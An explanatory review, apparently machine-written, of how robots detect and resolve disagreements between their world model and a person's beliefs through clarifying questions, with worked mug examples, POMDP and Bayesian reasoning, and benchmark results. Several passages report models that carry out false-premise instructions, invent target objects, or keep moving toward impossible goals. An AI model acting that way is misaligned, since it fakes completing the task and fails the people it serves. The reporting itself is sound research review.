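# Clarifying questions that resolve disagreements between a robot's and a person's models of the environment

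## The problem and the concepts it rests on

A clarifying question is one a robot asks a person to learn something it needs to know before or during a task. Some of these questions are about what the person's words mean (which cup is "the cup"?), and some are about what the person wants. Others are about facts of their shared environment, such as where an object is, whether a door is open, or whether someone has already done a step of the task. Questions about facts arise because the robot acts on a *world model*, its stored representation of the environment and of how its actions would change it. The person has their own beliefs about the same environment, the *person's model*, which the robot can only estimate. Either model can differ from the *world state*, the actual facts at a given moment. A *discrepancy* is a fact on which the world model and the person's model differ.

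### The mug and the lamp

A person at home asks a robot for "my blue mug from the shelf". After counting the request as some evidence for the shelf, the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the mug is in the dishwasher and with probability 0.4 that it is on the shelf. Searching the wrong place first wastes 60 seconds, while asking a question takes 5 seconds. The robot also assigns probability 0.5 to the hall lamp being on, but the lamp doesn't affect fetching the mug.

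Either the person or the robot could be wrong about the mug. Somebody else may have cleared the breakfast table without the person knowing, or the robot may have mistaken a different blue mug for this one, which never left the shelf. Both could also be wrong, if the mug is on a desk in the study. That last case is worse than it looks because the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 and leave nothing for the desk, so a robot that asks "dishwasher or shelf?" offers only wrong answers.

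The literature includes cases where the robot is wrong and cases where the person is. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistive robot that fails to help its user because it wrongly believes an appliance is open. A robot's stored facts also become outdated as it works, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) states more generally that a robot must reconcile the effects it predicted with what it then observes.

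*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which the person's information, rather than the robot's, was out of date. A human commander, directing a distant robot by voice, told it to continue down the hallway underneath the overhead light. The commander was looking at a photo taken before the robot's last move. The robot (in fact a hidden experimenter) replied that it saw no overhead light from its current position and offered a new photo. After receiving the photo, the commander gave a new instruction that used a red bucket as the landmark.

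"Discrepancy" is neutral about who has made the mistake, but other terms are less so. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "world-state mismatch" for any case where an instruction presupposes a condition that the robot cannot verify, including cases where the person is right and the robot has not looked.

### Four things that may be unclear

A robot that hesitates over a request may be missing any of four kinds of information, and each has its own remedy.

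| What is unclear | In the mug request | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The world state | Is the mug on the shelf or in the dishwasher? | Looking, or an answer from someone who knows |
| The object a phrase refers to | There are two blue mugs. Which one is "my" mug? | A detail that tells the two apart |
| What the robot can do | Can the arm reach the top shelf? | The robot's record of its own abilities, or a trial |
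| What the person wants | Would a clean glass do instead? | The person's own word |

*Reference resolution* means working out which object a phrase refers to, and a *preference query* is a question about what the person wants. In practice the rows overlap. A person might say "from the shelf" to report where the mug is, to tell one blue mug from another, or to ask for a clean mug instead of a used one, and a robot that guesses the wrong purpose will ask a useless question. The row on abilities also combines two cases that Besch and colleagues distinguish. A robot may lack an action altogether (nobody taught it to cut an apple), or it may have the action but lack a precondition at this moment (it can pour, but believes it is not yet holding the bottle). The second case is partly about the world state, since the robot may be wrong about what is in its gripper.

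Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) draw different distinctions in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, where they criticize researchers for using the three terms in the title interchangeably. They define *uncertainty* as missing knowledge, *ambiguity* as an expression having two or more readings, and *vagueness* as a concept lacking sharp boundaries, as in "clean this table thoroughly". In their example of uncertainty, a robot is told to pick up a toy car from under a table but can't see the car, and their remedy is for the robot to move and look. Asking is therefore only one way for a robot to fill a gap in its world model.

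For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people first-person videos of indoor scenes and had them write a total of 500 questions for a robot. The researchers judged that 32.4% of the questions lacked context the robot would need. This suggests that incomplete questions are ordinary, but the figure is a poor guide to the rate in any real home because the participants were asked to write questions about rooms they did not live in. The researchers then wrote a larger set of flawed questions and tested models on it. Some of these questions had a false presupposition, such as asking what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer such questions 39.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% for human participants.

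Newer models did no better when given instructions instead of questions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired 1,250 still images from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, and asked six vision-language models (which take in pictures and text) what they would do. GPT-5.4 held back on 3.6% of the 957 instructions that rested on a false premise, such as "turn off the monitor" when the monitor is already off. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most cautious of the six, held back on 28.5%. When several objects fitted the description, no model held back more than 6.0% of the time; they mostly picked one object and went ahead.

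These rates need careful interpretation. The instructions came from templates, another language model judged the replies, and every item called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The standard prompt also told the models to respond with what they would do to complete the task. Adding an explicit policy on holding back, with worked examples, raised GPT-5.4 Mini's overall rate from 15.4% to 88.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. Much of the low score therefore seems to reflect how the models interpreted the task. The benchmark also treats the image as the truth, so a false premise is always the person's error, whereas a kitchen robot's own records may be wrong.

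### Belief, entropy and planning with part of the picture

A robot can represent its uncertainty as a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over possible world states. Two places for the mug and two conditions for the lamp make four world states, and if the mug and the lamp are independent, the robot's belief gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A *belief update* is the change in those probabilities after the robot sees something or hears an answer.

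*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For the mug, the entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits. For the lamp, it is exactly 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. Entropy is zero when the robot is certain, and it would be 0.469 bits if the robot were 90% sure of the dishwasher.

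The lamp therefore has the higher entropy, and a robot that always asked about whatever it was least sure of would ask about the lamp. This is the reason to distinguish *information gain* (the expected fall in entropy from hearing an answer) from *value of information* (the expected improvement in the outcome of the task).

A robot never sees the whole state of the world, so it plans from its belief about that state. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes as a model of a decision-maker with incomplete information about the state of a system. Its main parts are a transition model (how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action), an observation model (what the robot is likely to perceive), and a reward. For the mug, the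 reward could be minus the number of seconds spent. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) writes the belief as b(s) = Pr(s | h), the probability of state s given the history h of past actions and observations.

Asking a question is one more action in this scheme. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) simplifies the framework by sorting actions into those that change the world and those that only yield information about it. A question about the mug is of the second kind, since it takes 5 seconds and changes the robot's belief without moving anything. Opening the dishwasher both changes the world and yields information, as real actions often do.

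The drawback is the amount of computation. Ten yes-or-no facts about a kitchen give 1,024 possible world states, and a planner has to evaluate sequences of actions and observations over all of them. According to Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, the method long seemed impractical for robots for this reason, until sampling-based solvers began to find good, though not optimal, plans in reasonable time.

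### Common ground

Probabilities describe one party's doubt but not what each party supposes about the other. For that, the field borrows the concept of *common ground* from the psychology of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, or roughly what both parties take to be shared between them. The person who asks for the mug "from the shelf" probably assumes it is common ground that the mug is there. The robot gives that a probability of only 0.4, so it does not accept the mug's location as common ground.

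Assumptions of this kind are presuppositions. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, observe that each participant in a conversation makes their own, and that these vary between participants, "though usually not too drastically". They were describing conversations between people, and the differences may be larger when one participant is a robot with a laser scanner and an incomplete log of the morning.

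People update their common ground through a process Clark and Brennan call *grounding*. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara responds "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan says "yeah". Her query belongs to the acceptance phase of Alan's question, and he has not succeeded in asking that question until they resolve her query. Grounding ends when both people believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener help correct it.

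The thing that gets settled in this process is what somebody meant. Robot and person could ground the mug request perfectly, down to the chip on the rim, and the mug would still be in the dishwasher. Questions about the world state have to go a step past grounding in this sense. (Roboticists also use "grounding" for connecting words to sensor data, for instance deciding which part of an image is the hallway. Bonial and colleagues point out that the two processes are distinct, though they often happen together.)

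### A robot that asked about doors

In *human-augmented mapping*, a person shows a robot around a building and the two build a map together. The robot's map is metric, made of distances and walls, while the person thinks in rooms and the connections between them. *Clarification dialogues in human-augmented mapping* (Kruijff, Zender and colleagues, 2006) described an early system in which the robot could ask about problems in the map as well as misheard sentences. It did this by applying the idea of grounding, from dialogue research, to the robot's own perceptions.

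Their robot drove about 20 metres through a cluttered office, a laboratory and a corridor with a human tutor who named the rooms. It added a node to its map at intervals. Whenever it passed through a narrow opening, it marked a door there and gave the nodes that followed a new room label. It could therefore mistake a gap between another robot and some bags on the floor for a door. It could detect the mistake only if it later returned to a node in the old room without going back through a door. When it found this contradiction, it asked, "Is there a door here?" The tutor said no, and the robot corrected the map.

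Over five runs, the robot placed 105 nodes. It marked 22 of them as doors, of which 14 were real and 8 false, and it missed one real door. By asking questions, the robot corrected 7 of the 8 false doors. The paper reports that correct labels rose from 92.38% to 98.10%, but the starting figure leaves out the missed door. With that error included, 96 of 105 labels (91.43%) were right before the questions and 103 after. A similar trial in a large lobby had similar results, though the paper gives no counts.

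The authors report several problems with this small pilot. When the robot's path had no loop, it found no contradictions and so asked no questions. In a conference room it did close a loop, but it had marked so many false doors between the chairs and the cupboards that the map was consistent but wrong. If it had noticed them, it would have asked about a door every other metre, which people would not tolerate for long. The word "here" could also cause errors, because the robot might be beside a real door by the time it asked, and the tutor could say yes in good faith about the wrong spot.

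The paper lists a clash between the robot's classification of a place and the person's description of it among the situations that call for a question. But the door experiment is also limited as evidence about disagreement between robot and person, because a contradiction within the robot's own map triggered the question, and the person's model was only the source of the answer.

### From discrepancy to agreement

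The 2006 robot always asked once its map had raised an issue. A robot that has to justify the 5 seconds has more to work out, in roughly this order:

1. Detect. The request presupposes that the mug is on the shelf, and the robot's belief gives that only 0.4.
2. Diagnose. "From the shelf" may be a claim about where the mug is, or it may be a wish for a clean one.
3. Choose. The robot could ask about the mug or the lamp, and only one of them bears on the errand.
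4. Decide whether to ask at all. It could also look, tell the person what it believes, or just set off for the dishwasher.
5. Word the question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) argues that a question which divides the options efficiently is still a poor one if people find it hard to answer.
6. Update. The answer shifts the 0.6 and the 0.4, by an amount that should depend on how likely the person is to be right.
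7. Check that robot and person now agree on where the mug is. If they do not, the robot is back at the first step with a new discrepancy, and perhaps with the study desk to consider.

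## Detecting that the robot and the person disagree about the environment

The disagreement in the mug request is easy to detect because the person said "from the shelf", which told the robot where they believed the mug was. Many requests are less specific. Somebody who says only "bring me my mug" may be just as firmly mistaken about where it is. Since the robot can't observe the person's model, it has to infer a discrepancy from what the person's words take for granted, what they have been able to see, or what they do.

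### What an instruction takes for granted

The instruction "Put the toy into the cup" makes sense only if the toy fits into the cup. Zhang and colleagues built their framework for world-state mismatches around such conditions. Their system lists the conditions an instruction depends on and tests them before the robot does anything irreversible.

The system keeps two descriptions of the world. Wₕ is the robot's guess at the world the person has in mind, including the person's intent and the physical conditions and social rules they assume. The robot infers Wₕ from the instruction and from cues such as hesitation or a shift of gaze. Wᵣ is the robot's own world model, which combines sensor readings, reports from digital sources (such as a smart lamp, a weather forecast or a calendar) and the rules the robot knows.

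An instruction q brings with it a set of conditions, C(q). For each condition φ in the set, satₕ(φ) is 1 if φ holds in the world the person has in mind, and satᵣ(φ) is 1 if the robot's own model supports φ. A mismatch exists if at least one condition has

satₕ(φ) = 1 and satᵣ(φ) = 0

In other words, the person assumes something that the robot cannot verify. While it works, the robot also computes an overall discrepancy score,

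Δ = λ₁Δ(physical) + λ₂Δ(digital) + λ₃Δ(norms) + λ₄Δ(intent)

in which each term measures one kind of difference between the two descriptions and each λ is a weight. The robot interrupts the task if the score exceeds a threshold τ, or if a separate yes-or-no check finds the instruction unsafe or forbidden. For the mug, suppose that the physical term equals the robot's probability that the mug is not on the shelf, which is 0.6, that its weight is 1, and that the other terms are zero. A threshold of 0.5 then produces an alert and a threshold of 0.7 does not. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal. The paper suggests adjusting it to the risk of the task, but gives no values for the threshold or the weights, so another laboratory could not rebuild the score from the description.

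The typing of mismatches is more concrete. It uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo (an old model for a paper of 2026), in two stages with a round of checking between them:

1. GPT-4 Turbo receives the instruction, the context and a short text summary of the robot's world model. It lists the assumptions behind the instruction, suggests which types of mismatch might apply and requests up to five checks.
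2. The robot carries out the checks, for example by measuring or weighing something, querying a device or looking up a rule.
3. GPT-4 Turbo receives the results and drops any suggested mismatch that they do not support.
4. If several mismatches remain, a fixed order of priority selects the main one. Safety comes first, followed by norms, conflicts between users and efficiency.

In the paper's worked example, the robot measures the toy at 7.2 cm across and the opening of the cup at 4.5 cm. These measurements contradict the assumption that the toy fits, and the recommended response is to ask the person for clarification.

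### Ten test scenes

The researchers tested the system on ten scenes, two for each of their five mismatch types. They ran each scene five times with small changes, such as moving the objects slightly.

| Type of mismatch | What the instruction wrongly assumes | Test scenes, with expected responses out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual or affordance | The action is physically possible | Put a toy into a cup that is too small (5); pour water into a container with holes (5) |
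| Temporal or sequence | The right earlier steps have happened | Turn off a light that is already off (5); put a toy on a shelf before grasping it (5) |
| Instruction logic | The action will have the desired effect | Put out a fire with water near live electricity (5); pass the water, in an opaque cup that may be nearly empty (4) |
| Social or ethical norm | The action is permissible | Enter a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign (5); photograph strangers (4) |
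| Multi-user conflict | Everyone's wishes are compatible | Turn off a television that a child wants on (3); continue a treatment that the patient wants to stop (3) |

The system gave the expected response in 44 of the 50 trials. It did worst on conflicts between users, which barely count as discrepancies in the sense used here, since the parent and the child both know that the television is on. The boundaries between the types are also unclear. For example, the researchers classify whether a cup has water in it under logic, although it is a fact about the world state.

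Three annotators, who did not see the system's output, also labelled each trial. The full system chose the same mismatch type as the annotators in 88% of trials, compared with 46% for GPT-4 Turbo without any checking and 64% for a version that requested evidence but skipped the revision stage. The checking therefore seems to contribute more than the language model's own judgement, but the researchers designed both the scenes and the weaker versions, and 50 trials of ten scenes is a small sample.

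Further ablations (tests with one component removed) show which evidence the system depends on. Without information about relative size, it never noticed in five trials that the toy was too big. Without information about the properties of single objects, it caught the holes in the container twice in five trials, and the researchers attribute both successes to luck. For the opaque cup, removing the step that adds checks to the robot's plan reduced detection from five trials in five to three. (The paper elsewhere gives the full system four in five on the same cup, so a difference of one trial means little.)

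Data from connected devices had the largest effect. For six scenes in which a device or digital record held the deciding fact, the researchers ran the revision stage on text alone, ten times per scene. GPT-4 Turbo identified the expected mismatch in 58 of 60 runs with the digital evidence in the prompt and in 10 of 60 without it. This result is less impressive than it looks because a prompt stating that the smart light is already off nearly gives the answer, and the test used no live devices.

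### Unverified conditions and false alarms

The definition's weakness is that satᵣ(φ) = 0 can mean either that the robot has evidence that φ is false or that it has no evidence either way. In the second case, the person may well be right.

Poor sensing makes this worse. Suppose an instruction depends on five conditions, all of them true, and the robot verifies each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. If it asks a question whenever it fails to verify a condition, it will ask unnecessarily in about 41% of such requests (1 − 0.9⁵).

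A simple fix is to sort conditions into supported, contradicted and unknown. A contradicted condition is a disagreement, while an unknown one is mainly a reason for the robot to look. The framework's second stage already does something similar. It keeps only mismatches where the checks have confirmed a violation, so it is stricter than the definition it is supposed to implement. For instance, in the runs without device reports, the robot could not verify that the light was on. The definition counts this as a mismatch, but GPT-4 Turbo identified the expected mismatch in none of the ten runs with the light.

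These tests don't show how many false alarms either version would produce, because the researchers built a mismatch into nearly every scene. The clearest exception was the opaque cup, which sometimes held enough water. They also describe a control scene with a bowl large enough for the toy, but it is not among the ten scenes they scored.

### When the object is not there

The most basic assumption behind an instruction is that its object exists. A robot without a separate check for this relies on its planner or control policy to detect when the object doesn't exist, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that both often fail to do so.

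*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models a written list of the objects in a simulated scene, along with a task that did not fit the list. In the most extreme version, the researchers listed the objects of an unrelated scene instead, so everything the task needed was missing. They counted how often the model's goals still included a missing object. With scenes from VirtualHome, a household simulator, the rate ranged from 20.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 70.7% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. With a second simulator, BEHAVIOR, it never exceeded 25.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the wording of the tasks. BEHAVIOR's tasks state which object goes where, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to work out which objects it needs, and the model fills in the usual ones.

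Feedback helped only partly. When the researchers named the invented objects and asked three of the smaller models to revise their goals, the rates in VirtualHome fell from between 66% and 71% to between 25% and 42%. Even goals that left out the missing object were not always sensible. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had none, one model set the goal of turning on the shower.

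These models were given the full list of objects, so a few lines of code could have checked each goal against it, though synonyms would complicate the check. When the researchers changed "bucket" to "pail" in the scene, models often still wrote "bucket" in their goals. A program that compared words would then report a missing object even though the robot and the person agree.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also struggled with photographs. Yeke and colleagues wrote 1,250 instructions that named an object not in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 75.2% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 59.4%, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (a model made for robots) on 31.7% and GPT-5.4 on 10.4%. GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with more reasoning. It abstained on 12.7% with reasoning turned off and on 4.6% at the highest setting, perhaps because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find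 a workaround.

Some of the replies that count as failures here may be reasonable. GPT-5.4's failures across the whole benchmark included 430 replies that invented a target and 287 that proposed to search for the object and then carry on. Inventing a target is plainly wrong, but a mug missing from one photograph may be just outside the frame, and a robot that can move ought to look for it. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by instruction, requires the agent to explore the region named in the instruction before it reports that the target is absent. It also shows the opposite error, in which an agent given a new "not found" action gives up too early.

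More seriously, control policies that turn images and words directly into movement can largely ignore both. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

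*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks. One group of tests changed the instruction to name an object or destination that was not in the scene, but left the scene itself unchanged. With the correct instruction, the policies completed the task they had learned 89.8% of the time on average. With the impossible instruction, they still completed that original task 64.3% of the time.

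The remaining runs were not refusals. To distinguish a policy that had stopped from one that had tried and failed, Hou and colleagues compared each failed run with a successful run of the same policy from the same starting position. Across all the kinds of impossible instruction tested, the arm still covered 59% to 74% of the usual distance towards its original target, depending on the policy. The researchers call this *failed persistence*. A robot's failure to complete an impossible task is therefore poor evidence that it noticed the problem.

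Prompting the policies to check the premises of the task did not reliably help. For one policy, π₀-FAST, the prompt reduced completion of the original task by 20.8 percentage points under impossible instructions and by 38.8 points under valid ones, so it mostly made the policy worse at following valid instructions. All eight policies output only movements, so they could not object in words. The premises therefore have to be checked before an instruction reaches a policy of this kind, unless the policy is trained to detect false premises. Hou and colleagues note that an earlier project has tried such training.

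### What the person has seen

A robot can check an instruction only after the person has given one. A robot that follows someone around the house can also keep track of what they have had a chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains two maps, one for the robot's own belief and one for its estimate of the person's. Each belief is a single set of object locations, without probabilities. Both start from the same map, made while the house was tidy, which gives each object a class, such as "cup", and a position.

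The system updates the two maps as follows:

1. The robot detects objects with a colour and depth camera, works out their positions and matches them to the objects already in its own map, choosing the match that requires the least total movement.
2. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from the line of their shoulders and hips, because head direction is unreliable from across a room.
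3. It works out which objects in its own map lie within the person's field of view with no wall in between, and copies their positions into the person's map.
4. If it lost sight of the person for a while, it computes a likely path between the two sightings and repeats the third step along that path.

An object in the robot's map counts as a discrepancy if it is farther than a set distance from every object of the same class in the person's map. If the person left before someone cleared the breakfast table, their map still has the mug on the shelf, while the robot's has it in the dishwasher. The robot can detect this discrepancy before anyone asks for the mug.

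The researchers measured the error in the robot's estimate of the person's map as the average distance the objects in one map would have to move to match the other, treating objects of the same class as interchangeable. They tested the system in the VirtualHome simulator, where a person comes home to find that most things have moved and walks through the house for about a minute with the robot behind them. The error averaged 0.356 metres per object. Part of that came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing in the house had moved.

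Replacing parts of the system with perfect information from the simulator hardly changed the error, which stayed between 0.344 and 0.378 metres. The researchers take this as a sign that the robot's perception was good. It also suggests that the test was easier in one respect than working in a real home would be, where the person will often have been in another room for an hour. Switching off the estimate of the person's path gave an error of 0.345 metres, no worse than with it on, presumably because the robot was walking behind the person and rarely lost them.

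The "person" was also a simulated character who noticed everything in view and updated its map by the same rule as the robot. Real people can miss things in plain view, such as their keys. The result therefore shows that the robot can work out what was visible from where, which is necessary but not sufficient for estimating a person's beliefs. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, a Stretch RE2, and report that it could maintain its own map (with substantial hardware limitations), identify a person and infer their belief, but they give no figures. They point out that nobody has yet collected data on what people in a home or workplace are aware of, which a proper test would need.

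Most discrepancies such a system finds won't matter. Kolb and colleagues therefore had a language model, in 207 queries, select the ones relevant to an activity such as making a sandwich or doing the laundry. When the model considered objects one at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of its selections were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it was given the whole list at once, 56% of its selections were relevant, and it found 86% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because they expect people to tolerate missing advice more readily than wrong advice.

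The method fills in the person's map by copying from the robot's own, so the robot can never conclude that the person knows something it doesn't. Better cameras would not remove this limitation. Suppose the person takes the mug out of the dishwasher while the robot is charging and puts it on the shelf. The robot's map still has the mug in the dishwasher. If the robot works out that the person has since looked into the dishwasher, it copies the outdated position into their map and finds no disagreement. If it does find one, it assumes that the person's map is out of date. That suits a robot whose job is to inform people, as in this demonstration, but a robot that needs to ask questions has to allow for its own map being wrong.

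### When the person does something unexpected

A person's actions can reveal a belief that the robot could not have inferred beforehand. Suppose a person wants the mug and the robot expects them to open the dishwasher. If they walk to the shelf instead, something in the robot's model of the situation is probably wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which this kind of surprise is a reason to ask a question. Unlike much earlier work on *model reconciliation* (bringing two parties' models into agreement on what matters for a task), the framework does not assume that either party starts with the correct model.

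The framework represents what each party knows as a set of facts. The robot uses its own facts to compute a policy for itself, πᴿ, and a prediction of what the person will do, πᴿ⁽ᴴ⁾. The person has an actual policy, πᴴ, and expectations about what the robot will do, πᴴ⁽ᴿ⁾. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees the person act differently than it predicted (πᴿ⁽ᴴ⁾ ≠ πᴴ).

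In the second case, the robot asks for clarification by filling in a template with what it expected and what the person did. For the mug, it might say, "I expected you to open the dishwasher, but you went to the shelf. Can you explain?" The robot then uses a language model to determine from the reply whether its own facts or the person's are incomplete, and to propose what to add. If the robot's facts have changed, a second language model rewrites the robot's planning model and the robot explains the update. If the person was missing a fact, the robot tells them. The person then restates what the robot told them, to confirm that they understood it. The process is complete when each party's prediction of the other is within a small distance ε of what the other intends to do.

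Comparing behaviour usefully screens out disagreements that don't matter. The robot and the person may disagree about the hall lamp without either doing anything that surprises the other. But the method can also miss important disagreements. Suppose the mug is in the dishwasher, and the robot has correctly worked out that the person believes it is on the shelf. The robot will expect the person to walk to the shelf, so it won't be surprised when they do, even though the two disagree about where the mug is. To detect this disagreement, the robot would have to compare its model of the environment directly with the person's, or wait for the person to interrupt when they see it heading for the dishwasher.

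The 2025 paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. Participants would prepare and host a dinner party with the robot, and the researchers would count how many facts would have to change to make the person's and the robot's sets of facts identical. Both would start with correct but incomplete information, and the union of their sets would be the ground truth. This design tests whether the robot and the person can fill each other's gaps, which is easier than settling a contradiction. If one believes the mug is on the shelf and the other believes it is in the dishwasher, the union of their beliefs can't serve as the ground truth because both beliefs can't be true.

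A surprising action reveals less about what a person believes when it has other likely explanations. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to believe the mug is on the shelf or in the dishwasher. Of people who believe it is on the shelf, 90% would walk there next. Of those who believe it is in the dishwasher, 20% would walk to the shelf anyway, for a plate. After seeing the person go to the shelf, the robot should assign a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, to their believing the mug is there. If the coffee is on the same shelf, so that 60% of the second group would go there anyway, the probability is only 0.6, and the person may well answer the robot's question by saying they wanted coffee.

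## Telling a disagreement about facts from a disagreement about goals

A request, like an action, can be ambiguous because it depends on both what the person wants and what they believe, and the robot observes only the request. If the robot picks the wrong explanation, it may try to correct a belief that was already right or infer a preference the person doesn't have.

### One request with two explanations

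A person might make a simpler request than the one for the blue mug, such as "Bring me a mug from the shelf." In the robot's world model, the clean mugs are in the dishwasher and the only mug on the shelf is old and dusty. The person may want any clean mug and mistakenly think there is one on the shelf. Or they may specifically want the mug on the shelf, perhaps because it has a thick handle.

Suppose that either explanation would lead to this request with probability 0.9, and that the robot gave the mistaken belief a probability of 0.7 beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the request are

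(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 0.7 / 0.3

The second fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. Here it is 1, so the request does not change the robot's odds.

Some questions don't help the robot tell a mistaken belief from a wish for a particular mug. If it asks, "Is there a mug on the shelf?", the person will probably say yes in either case. The same is true of "Do you want the one from the shelf?", even though that question is about a wish. A better question is "Would a clean mug from the dishwasher do?" A person with the mistaken belief might say yes with probability 0.95, and a person who wants the particular mug might do so with probability 0.10, mostly out of politeness. The likelihood ratio for a yes is then 9.5, so a yes raises the probability of the mistaken belief from 0.7 to about 0.96, while a no lowers it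 to about 0.11.

This question works because it describes a situation where the two explanations lead to different choices. The robot could get much the same information by saying "The clean mugs are in the dishwasher" and waiting to hear whether the person changes the request.

### What goes wrong when the robot guesses

If the robot mistakes the false belief for a preference, it brings the dusty mug and records that this person likes mugs from the shelf. The next week, the person loads and runs the dishwasher, then asks for a mug. They now know where the clean mugs are, but the robot goes to the shelf again. A belief about where things are can change within the hour, whereas a robot will normally expect a preference to last, so it keeps making the error after the person's belief has changed.

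*BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes a similar case from software. A user sees a missing-module error and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The user is working in the wrong software environment, so reinstalling the package would do what they asked but not fix the error.

The robot makes the reverse mistake when it treats the person's wish for the old mug as ignorance. It explains that the clean mugs are in the dishwasher and fetches one, so the person gets an unnecessary correction and the wrong mug. The robot may also conclude that the person is unreliable about where things are and give too little weight to their next report, which is accurate.

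A robot can avoid some needless corrections by staying silent about a person's false belief until the belief blocks what the person is doing, as when someone looks for an apple in the wrong place. *MindHelper* (2026) uses this rule in its tests. To follow it, the robot still has to work out that the person is looking for the apple.

### Why more observation may not settle it

For a goal g, a belief b and an observed action a, the robot's problem in its simplest form is

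P(g, b | a) ∝ P(g) P(b) P(a | b, g)

If two pairs of goal and belief make the action equally likely, observing it doesn't change their relative odds. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version of this formula for a whole sequence of actions, but assumes the person has perfect knowledge of the environment. This assumption makes the calculation manageable by ruling out false beliefs.

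Other evidence can help estimate P(b). A record of what the person has seen, such as the one Kolb and colleagues build, can distinguish a belief from a wish when the action alone cannot. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), Mia moves David's mug to the dishwasher while he is away. When he later looks around the kitchen, the robot concludes that he thinks the mug is still on the table. If he had watched her load the dishwasher, the same behavior would need another explanation.

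Economists have the same problem when they try to infer what people want from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey their methods together with *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine-learning term for inferring a reward function (a numerical description of what someone wants) from behaviour. In the standard model, choices reveal only differences in value:

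log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person chooses action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value they place on that action, which depends on both what they want and what they expect to happen. According to the survey, a problem with 10 situations and 3 actions has 321 unknown quantities describing the person's wishes, expectations and patience, but their behaviour provides only 20 numbers.

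Researchers usually separate expectations from rewards by making an assumption about one of them. They can assume that people's expectations are correct and infer the rewards, though they need further assumptions to find a unique answer, or they can start with known rewards and infer the expectations. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, on the reasonable assumption that a server wants to win the game.

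Observing someone in several environments can also help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that this can remove some of the ambiguity about rewards, in one setting with only a few environments. But the result assumes that the agent behaves optimally, so it doesn't cover someone who looks for clean mugs on the wrong shelf.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing more of a person's behaviour can't separate their goals from their errors without an assumption about how the two produce that behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. For any behaviour π and any reward R, there is a planner such that p(R) = π, because one possible planner produces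 π whatever the reward. Somebody who always takes the old mug may love it, may not care, or may hate it and consistently choose against their own preferences. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of the same behaviour with about the same complexity.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to a robot that asks questions too. A question helps only if the robot assumes something about how people answer, for instance that they usually tell the truth about mugs. This is a much weaker assumption than that they plan perfectly.

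The ambiguity does not always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a system which only imitates a person does not need to recover their true preferences. A robot can repeat yesterday's errand in an unchanged kitchen without knowing why the person wanted it done that way, but it needs to know why once something changes, such as the shelf being empty.

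### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

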